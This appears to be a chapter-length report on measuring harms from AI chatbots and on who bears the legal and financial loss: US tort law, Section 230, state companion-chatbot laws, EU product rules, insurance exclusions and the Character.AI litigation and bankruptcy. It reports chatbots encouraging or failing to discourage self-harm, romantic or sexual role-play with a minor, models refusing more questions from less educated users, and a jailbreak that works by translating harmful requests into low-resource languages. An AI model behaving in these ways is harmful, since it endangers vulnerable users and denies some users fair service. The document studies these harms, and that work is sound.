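These conversations are hard to count accurately because they are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 8 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. That adds about 10 false alarms. The company would report a rate of 0.18% when the true rate is 0.10%, and more than half of the people flagged would be false positives. If engineers then cut the false alarms to one in 10,000, the reported rate would fall to 0.09%, even though the users had not changed.

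Later figures are sparse. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of distress. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and says that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Like Fernway's 0.1%, the reassuring average can hide a small group of heavy users. Among a million teenagers, "fewer than 2%" could still mean nearly 20,000, and they are the ones a safety team would want to know about. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says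 OpenAI also found that users paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a comparison group.

The October 2025 estimates leave a large gap in Fernway's table because they don't break users down by age, sex, country or language. A subgroup could have a rate of 4% even though the overall rate is 0.15%.

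### Why prevalence is not causation

Suppose Fernway finds that 0.15% of its users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Some of them would be planning suicide even if Fernway had never existed. People in distress may also seek out a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour, so the rate among users could be higher than in the general population even if the chatbot was helping them. A low rate is also weak evidence that the product is safe, since it might attract mostly healthy people and make some of them ill.

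Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, because it couldn't exist without the product. But the loneliness behind the attachment may have come first, and without ChatGPT the person might have spent the evening on a different app.

Measuring harm under the counterfactual account means comparing how people fared with the product to how the same people would have fared without it. A randomised trial comes closest to this because it assigns people to different versions by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents a trial of this kind that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab to study chatbot use and emotional well-being.

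Trials are much better at detecting common, mild effects than rare, severe ones. At a weekly rate of 0.15%, a trial with 1,000 ordinary volunteers would include one or two people showing signs of suicidal planning in any given week. Recruiting people already in crisis would provide enough cases, but no ethics board should let researchers assign them to a version of the product that the researchers suspect is dangerous.

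Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated how often chatbots respond badly to people who are already distressed. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to estimated numbers of American users across all the main chatbots, and calculated that people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied these totals by the share of responses that encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. That share fell from 60% to about a third, but the estimated number of bad responses still rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million because there were three times as many conversations.

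The estimated level of harm is probably much too high. The shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail on them, and OpenAI warns that error rates in those tests are not representative of ordinary traffic. The trend is more believable, as long as the exaggeration was about the same in both years. Mengesha and colleagues are only moderately confident in it. Their model gives a 59% weight to growing use with falling harm per conversation, 10% to growing harm per conversation, and 32% to no clear classification. They also note that treating all conversations alike, regardless of the user's age, may hide differences between groups. For example, the risk for teenagers could have risen while the overall risk fell.

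### Experiments that vary the user

Researchers can test whether a model treats groups differently by asking it the same questions and changing only who appears to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by placing a short biography of the user before test questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to do worse for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

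Since the questions were identical, the biographies must have caused the difference. Neither incident records nor usage data can support a conclusion like that. But few real users start by describing their schooling, and a model that has to infer it from spelling and vocabulary may behave differently. Newer models have also replaced all three, so the percentages don't describe today's products. The method still works, and Fernway could use it to test Wren in an afternoon.

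Language can affect safety as well as accuracy. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Zulu speakers were getting a less safe product, but anyone with a translation tool could exploit the same gap, so the victims could be anywhere.

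The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers tried before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections failed and a few were worse in the new mode. Testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert.

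OpenAI disputes this last result. According to 凤凰网, its spokesperson said that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Both sides may be right about what the system does. A new account is unusual, but a teenager in crisis might well open one that night, and a delay of several hours would matter a great deal.

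The test compares the product before and after a change, so it doesn't show whether teenagers get worse answers than adults. To find that out, Fernway would send the same messages from accounts that differ only in the user's age, and have people grade the answers without knowing which account each came from. If Wren handles 5% of adults' messages badly and 10% of teenagers', Fernway needs roughly 430 messages from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

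Fernway can't learn from an experiment how often the situation comes up, so it has to return to usage data. If 3,000 teenagers a month each send Wren one message about suicide, a failure rate of 10% means 300 bad answers, 150 more than if Wren handled their messages as well as it handles those of adults. A bad answer isn't itself a harm, and incident records can establish only that some of the 300 end in injury, not how many.

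### Lorenz curves and the Gini index

Economists have a standard way of describing how unequally income is distributed, and researchers have started to apply it to AI harm. To draw a Lorenz curve for harm, line people up from the least harmed to the most harmed. The horizontal axis is the share of people counted so far, and the vertical axis is their share of the total harm. If everyone suffers equally, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more the harm falls on a few people, the further the curve sags below it. The Gini index turns the sag into a number:

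Gini = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

It is 0 when harm is equal and approaches 1 when a tiny minority suffers all of it.

In Fernway's example, 98% of users suffer 20% of the harm and the remaining 2% suffer 80%. If everyone within a group faces the same risk, the curve runs straight from the origin to (0.98, 0.20), and from there to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.098 + 0.012 = 0.11, so the Gini index is 0.78.

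If Fernway calculates the index across its 10 million individual users, 99.9% of them suffer no harm, so the index is 0.999 if the harms are equally bad. It would be the same if harm occurred purely at random. For a rare harm, the index is therefore informative only when it compares groups, and someone has to choose those groups first. The index also doesn't identify who is worst off, so it could be 0.78 whether the worst-affected 2% are children or adults.

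Vei and colleagues adapted the idea for data without numerical severity. Their method ranks stakeholder groups by how severe harm to each would be, then gives a type of harm a higher score when it is annotated as affecting highly ranked groups. Political and physical harms scored highest. This method at least concerns groups of people, but its ranking of those groups is a judgement made at the start.

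*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) measures how unevenly AI incidents are spread across severity ratings, rather than across groups of people. It uses Lorenz zonoids, which extend the Lorenz curve to several measurements at once. The data are 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident for ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity. For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues count how many incidents received each rating from 1 to 5, and calculate the unevenness from those counts.

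Environmental harm scores highest on Giudici and colleagues' main index, at 0.461, and malicious content scores lowest, at 0.359. The index would be 0.462 if every incident received the same rating on all three measures, so environmental harm scores high because nearly all its incidents share the same rating. That rating is low, since environmental harm comes last on a separate score of how far each type's ratings reach towards the severe end. Malicious content has the lowest index partly because more of its incidents received serious ratings, which makes its ratings more spread out. The index therefore doesn't show which type of harm is most serious or which falls on the fewest people.

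Giudici and colleagues state that a high index does not by itself mean that harm is more severe, more common or affects more people. They still suggest that the high-scoring types may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. That is hard to justify when the top score comes from incidents with almost uniformly low ratings. The index measures how severity ratings are concentrated across incidents. The tracker doesn't attach those ratings to the harmed parties, so each incident counts once, whether it injures one person or a thousand.

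## Who the law makes responsible, and what companies have reason to prevent

Suppose Fernway has measured Wren's harms and expects the companion to injure about fifty people a year. How hard Fernway tries to prevent those injuries will depend partly on how much of the loss it has to pay for.

### Placing losses on whoever can avoid them cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. His rule of thumb is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, bear the loss. That party will then take the precaution if it is cheaper than paying for the harm.

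The former girlfriend could protect herself only by removing every photo of her face from the internet, including those her friends had posted. Fernway could train Wren to refuse. The man with the photograph could avoid the harm most easily, by leaving her picture alone, so a literal reading of the rule makes him bear the loss. But the threat of a lawsuit deters only someone who expects to be caught and has money to lose. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as who is in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the answer. That is usually Fernway, which sees thousands of such requests that the victims never see.

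Judge Learned Hand had put the weighing into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that its owner was careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the probability, P is the reduction. For Fernway, B includes the annoyance to users whose harmless requests Wren refuses, as well as engineers' salaries.

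Hand's formula is a test for negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Suppose Fernway buys every safeguard that passes the test, and ten people still suffer losses of $5 million each. Those ten people bear the $50 million under negligence, while Fernway bears it under strict liability.

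### When a worthwhile safeguard doesn't pay

Now suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and prevents all fifty injuries, each causing $5 million in harm. It easily passes Hand's test, since it prevents $250 million in harm for $20 million. But Fernway saves only what it would otherwise have paid out.

| Share of losses recovered from Fernway | Fernway saves | After paying for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
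| 5% | $12.5 million | −$7.5 million |
| 8% | $20 million | 0 |
| 20% | $50 million | +$30 million |
| 100% | $250 million | +$230 million |

If Fernway pays for only 5% of the harm, it has no financial reason to add the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent harm worth more than twelve times its cost. Fernway would break even at 8%, which is the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it prevents. The 5% is invented, but victims can fail to recover their full losses. Some never learn that AI was involved, some can't prove that it caused their injury, and others settle for a fraction of their loss.

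Courts could in principle correct for this by increasing awards to the few claimants who succeed. If victims recover 5% of losses, each award would have to be twenty times the claimant's actual loss. The US Supreme Court made that difficult in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation.

Larger awards also don't solve what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article: a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose Fernway is worth $200 million and there is a one-in-ten chance that a flaw in Wren causes $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but Fernway's expected payment is only $20 million, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $200 million. It would turn down a $30 million safeguard that removed the whole risk. Shavell noted that such a company also has less reason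 to buy liability insurance, because part of the coverage would protect its victims rather than its owners. Chatbot companies can run out of money too, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows.

Companies also have reasons besides liability to prevent harm. Fernway may fear bad press or losing subscribers, and some of its staff will not want to hurt anyone. But subscribers are more likely to leave over harm to people like themselves than over harm to a stranger in a photograph, so market pressure probably does the least to protect non-users.

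### The case for holding users responsible

The man who uploads the photograph acts deliberately. Most people would blame him before they blamed the maker of his camera or photo editor, and making Fernway pay may let him escape responsibility. Other users ignore clear warnings. An adult who has read that Wren is a machine, makes mistakes and is no substitute for a doctor has made a choice, and treating that choice as a product defect is somewhat disrespectful. Users would also have less reason to take care if companies paid for every bad outcome.

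Companies often can't tell which users are dangerous. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and a woman later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A duty to report every user who sounds threatening would lead companies to report many harmless people to the police.

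Liability can also suppress products that do more good than harm. If Wren talks ten people out of suicide and makes things worse for an eleventh, Fernway may have to compensate the eleventh person's family, but nobody pays it for helping the ten. Fernway then has reason to withdraw Wren or make it refuse every conversation about suicide, and the ten would lose that help either way. Similarly, lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the vaccine market in the early 1980s, and in 1986 Congress set up a no-fault fund to compensate injured children.

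These arguments are strong for the forty-year-old who chose to subscribe but much weaker for the thirteen-year-old. Warnings also may not work as usual on a product designed to win the user's trust. The argument from choice doesn't apply to the former girlfriend, because she made no choice. Her ex-boyfriend's guilt doesn't settle whether Fernway is liable too, since the law can hold both responsible. The point about useful products still applies in her case, but it has to be judged for the particular safeguard, and refusing to undress real people would take very little away from Wren's other users.

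### Negligence and product defects in American law

Most American injury claims rest on state law, which varies. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury with a real loss. A user's crime or suicide can break the chain of causation, particularly if the company could not have foreseen it. Fernway would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the sexual images, because its product team predicted them.

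A product defect claim focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an inadequate warning, or its design. For design, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, which is in effect Hand's weighing again. Wren without the photo upload is an obvious alternative, and Fernway's notes on why it rejected that version could become the claimant's best evidence. Bystanders as well as buyers can generally bring these claims.

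The harder question is whether a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. Lawyers suing chatbot companies therefore tend to attack design features, such as a weak age check or a character that claims to be human, as well as the words on the screen. A federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI in *Garcia*.

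Many states bar product claims for purely financial loss, so an older person who sends savings to a scammer may have no claim against the company whose model wrote the scammer's messages, no matter how badly the model was designed.

### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The protection doesn't cover content that the service is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

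A chatbot writes new sentences, so the natural reading of Section 230 is that its company helped to create them. The counterargument is that the user supplied the prompt and other people wrote the training text, which makes the model something like an elaborate search engine. This argument is strongest when a chatbot merely quotes a web page, and weak for Wren's declarations of love. Grok's images show that one business can both host content and create it. Hosting a picture that a user made elsewhere is a familiar Section 230 case, but generating the picture is not.

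Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots and that more than twenty lawsuits against OpenAI were pending in June 2026. Florida, the first state to sue the company, filed one of them and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

The defence has also become less valuable where it does apply. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the ruling, arguing that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases before they became expensive. The ruling may also let claimants with good cases get further before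 a company can stop them.

In Germany, where Section 230 does not apply, a court has reached a similar view about authorship. Techdirt's *liability* describes how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. The publishers were harmed by answers to other people's searches. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and granted a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading the claims.

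### State laws on companion chatbots

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and this minimum makes small claims worth bringing.

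A second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", takes effect in January 2027, and its main duties start on 1 July. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on whether a system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, not on how the company markets it. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Unless a parent changes the settings, a child is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next. Wren's notes on earlier conversations would be off by default, although the rules on memory are looser from age 16. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging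 the child to rely on it for emotional support.

A harmed child can sue for actual damages and legal fees, but the law sets no $1,000 minimum award. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Gonzalez (2026) notes in *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* that the law does not define this term. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 4,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $20 million, enough to pay for the safeguard in the example above. The law assigns these penalties to the prosecutors' offices and a state enforcement fund, so the children would receive none of the money.

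The wording leaves at least three gaps.

- The right to sue attaches only to certain duties of operators that allow children. If Fernway bans children and its age check fails, a prosecutor can act, but the thirteen-year-old apparently can't sue under this law. He could still sue in negligence.
- The law deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, such as break reminders, without a delayed date, while their replacements start in July. For the first half of 2027 neither set seems to apply.
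- A former girlfriend aged 30 gets nothing. The text gives the right to "a child" and not "a child user", so a fourteen-year-old whose classmate had Wren make a sexual deepfake of her might have a claim, but that is a reading no court has tested.

Other states have also passed or proposed chatbot laws. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that prohibits 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

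### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue over AI harms. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation to do this. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has announced a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this as a break with much of his party and the White House.

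Others would limit what states can do. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Adam's Law might survive because it regulates a finished product, but a company could argue that rules on what a chatbot may write are rules on how to train it.

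*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader plan that Senate negotiators have discussed. Developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, and federal law would override state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has spoken of biological and nuclear threats. No text had been published by mid-September, so it is uncertain how far the override would reach. If it were broad, people harmed by companion chatbots could lose state protections in exchange for a federal duty aimed at catastrophic risks.

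### The European Union's new product rules

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and keeps their basic principle that an injured person must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not fault.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for it (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so Fernway could not avoid liability on the grounds that another company had trained the model behind Wren. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release.

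As in the mushroom case, it is uncertain whether liability extends to harmful words. The directive's preamble excludes "information" from its definition of a product and gives e-books as an example. Fernway might argue that a harmful sentence from Wren is information. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the sentence for a distressed user. The claimant's argument seems stronger when the product is a companion, but this is less obvious when a chatbot gets a fact wrong.

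The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. If the former girlfriend develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder, she may have a claim even though she never used Wren. She could not claim for humiliation without a diagnosis. Her ex-boyfriend's part in the harm would not reduce what Fernway owes her, but a user's own carelessness can reduce that user's compensation.

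Proof is usually the hardest part of a claim for someone outside the company. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

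Many of the people on Fernway's list still fall outside the directive. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, which excludes most fraud victims. Discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself, so someone jailed after a false facial recognition match would need a physical or diagnosed psychological injury to claim. Companies can't claim, so the Munich publishers couldn't have used the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

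Timing will exclude others, because the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot that launched earlier stays under the old rules unless an update changes it substantially enough to count as a new product. Lawyers will probably dispute which model updates meet that test. If a government misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company.

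In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some for harms that the product rules do not cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the AI Act offers little to an injured person, because it imposes duties and fines on companies but creates no right to damages.

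### How terms of service move the loss

Companies also try to limit their liability by contract. In late 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's cap was $100 or six months' payments. OpenAI sent most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury and barred class actions, though new users had thirty days to opt out. Anthropic left disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

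OpenAI's terms would cap its liability to a subscriber paying $20 a month at $240. If the cap were enforced as written, a subscriber with a $5 million injury would bear 99.995% of the loss. Courts won't always enforce it. California, for example, does not enforce limits on liability for deliberate injury, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. In the EU, a company can't use a contract to limit its liability under the product directive.

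In September 2025, a mother testified anonymously to a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at fifteen. She said the company had also argued that those terms capped its liability at $100. The company denied having claimed that limit in her case. Even if a family would eventually defeat such arguments, it must spend time and pay legal fees before anyone considers the injury.

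The former girlfriend has an advantage here. She never accepted Fernway's terms, so neither the cap nor the arbitration clause should bind her.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, tend to favour the company providing the AI. OpenAI's terms required business customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims arising from their use of its services. If a counselling practice offers clients a chatbot built on OpenAI's model and a client sues both the practice and OpenAI, the practice might have to pay OpenAI's share. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to protect business customers in return, but mainly against copyright claims. JPMorgan similarly leaves customers with the financial losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA.

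### Insurers' exclusions

A business with a claim against it would normally turn to its insurer. In 2025, however, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI, intended for policies that cover directors and professional services. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ISO, which writes model policy forms for American insurers, has offered standard exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. These are for general liability policies, the ordinary cover that pays when a business injures somebody.

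*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, but it was reached within eight months of the forms' release. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the missing cover. By November the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned that most clients hadn't checked. Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so insurers and policyholders are left to argue about cover after someone has been hurt.

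An exclusion may do some good when the company is large and solvent, because the company then pays for the harm itself and has more reason to prevent it. For a small company, the exclusion brings back Shavell's problem. Suppose the counselling practice owns $200,000 and has a $1 million policy, and its chatbot causes a client a $5 million injury. With the policy, the client could recover up to $1.2 million from the practice. With an AI exclusion, she could get at most $200,000 from it, and collecting that would bankrupt her counsellor.

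## What injured people have received so far

No public register lists the people AI products have injured and the money each has received. The closest substitute is a count by incident. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, the news-based collection that Vei and colleagues also used. One incident can appear in several rows.

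| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement from those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The 51% is less encouraging than it may look, because denials count as statements. The total includes Tesla's response to a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, in which the company published vehicle logs suggesting that the driver was at fault.

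Xiao and colleagues count compensation, penalties and removals as "remedy" and find at least one of them in 25% of incidents. About a quarter of the incidents with a remedy involved compensation. Fines generally go to the regulator, and removing a picture doesn't pay for the harm it has already done. Compensation amounts varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation had suffered from its autocomplete suggestions, while an American background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports.

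To get these numbers, three researchers read all the incidents and found 671 that had led to concrete action. They built their categories from a random 200 of those, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then applied the categories to the whole collection. On 200 incidents that people had also coded, the model was right 87% of the time about which actions followed and 79% of the time about who took them. That accuracy is adequate for common responses but shaky for rare ones. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 compensation cases would be mistakes. It may also have missed some payments.

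The count misses confidential settlements, so the share of these incidents that ended in payment may be higher than 6%. But people whose injuries never reached the news have probably received less than those whose injuries did. An incident also counts as compensated even if only one of a thousand victims gets a refund.

Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents and affected non-users in only 27. One of the 84 concerns the death of a boy, Sewell Setzer III. It counts as a lawsuit rather than a settlement because the case settled more than a year after the data ended.

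### One case from injury to settlement

Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, in April 2023. The facts here come from his mother's complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. He withdrew to his bedroom and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and thought social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024.

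His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company (Tech Justice Law, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*). Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death (Tech Policy Press, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*). She later told a Senate committee that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son in his last months (Garcia, 2025).

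She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had far more money. In August 2024 Character Technologies had announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders. Press reports at the time said that much of the money bought out the start-up's investors. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

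All the defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She allowed the wrongful death and deceptive trade practices claims but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

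Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. A claim about a missing age check is clearly of the first kind. A claim about a character's declaration of love is harder to classify, since the claimant can call the declaration a design choice and the company can call it expression.

The judge left the speech question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, which left her free to decide otherwise after hearing more evidence. FIRE calls her analysis cursory. The company had argued that courts had for decades rejected similar claims against other media. The company had no automatic right to appeal at that point, and the case ended before a higher court could settle either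 question. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

On 7 January 2026, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed in principle to settle several suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. The parties still had to complete the final documents. Legal Newsline dates Judge Conway's order affirming the dismissal of the case to the same day and says that few details of the settlement came out. Nobody outside the settlement can tell what Garcia received or what each company contributed, so other families cannot use it to judge an offer.

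### Claims against a bankrupt company

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after the settlement. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business in filings as unsustainable even without its legal costs, so lawsuits alone may not explain the product's failure. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by the time it filed for bankruptcy.

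American bankruptcy law pays creditors roughly in this order:

1. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, up to the value of those assets.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers and bankers.
3. Priority debts, such as certain wages and taxes.
4. Creditors without security, including suppliers and most people with injury claims.
5. Shareholders.

Character.AI's Chapter 11 filing freezes most lawsuits against the company. Claimants must instead submit a claim by a deadline, which is hard on people who don't yet know that the app injured them. Bereaved families are in the same group as the company's ordinary suppliers, as unsecured creditors. The company listed more than 200 parties to notify, and no official committee represented unsecured creditors when it filed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

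A family that had already settled and received its money in the spring can probably keep it. A bankrupt company can generally reclaim payments to ordinary creditors only if it made them in the 90 days before it filed, a period that began in mid-July in this case. A family that had settled but is still waiting for the company's share would join the fourth group. Any share Google owed should be safe, because Google isn't bankrupt.

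When Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, it had more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million bid from Disney for a licence to some of its technology (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). If that had been the only money, creditors as a group could have recovered at most 40 cents on the dollar before costs, and the lowest-priority creditors might have received nothing. The total debt may also grow, since nobody knows what the undecided injury claims are worth.

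The auction on 1 December produced better offers. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, describes the platform's buyer as a vehicle that a New York venture fund set up in November. Only $24.7 million of the buyer's offer is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

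The two bids therefore bring in $44.7 million in cash, still less than the reported debt. If, hypothetically, secured lenders and bankruptcy costs took $15 million of that and unsecured claims came to $60 million, each unsecured creditor would get just under 50 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would then receive about $2.5 million. Neither sale is final until the court approves it, and the hearing is on 7 and 8 December.

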